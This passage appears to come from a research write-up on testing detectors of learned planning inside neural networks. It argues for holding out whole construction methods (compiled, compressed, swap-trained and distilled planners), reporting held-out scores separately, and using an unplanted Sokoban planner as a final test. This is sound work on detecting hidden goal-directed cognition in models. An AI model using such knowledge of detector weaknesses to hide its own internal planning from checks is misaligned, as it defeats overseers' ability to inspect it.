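The experimenter should hold back whole construction methods, not just individual networks. A thousand planners from one compiler all carry traces of that compiler, so a detector can learn those traces from 900 of them and then do well on the other 100. Developers should ideally tune their detector on compiled and compressed planners, then test it on planners made by swap training and distillation. If it scores 95% on the familiar methods and 55% on the new ones, the 55% is the better guide to how it will do on ordinary networks, and averaging the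 two would hide the drop. The test should also include a round without any reference model. The Sokoban network, whose planner nobody planted, could serve as a last held-out case.
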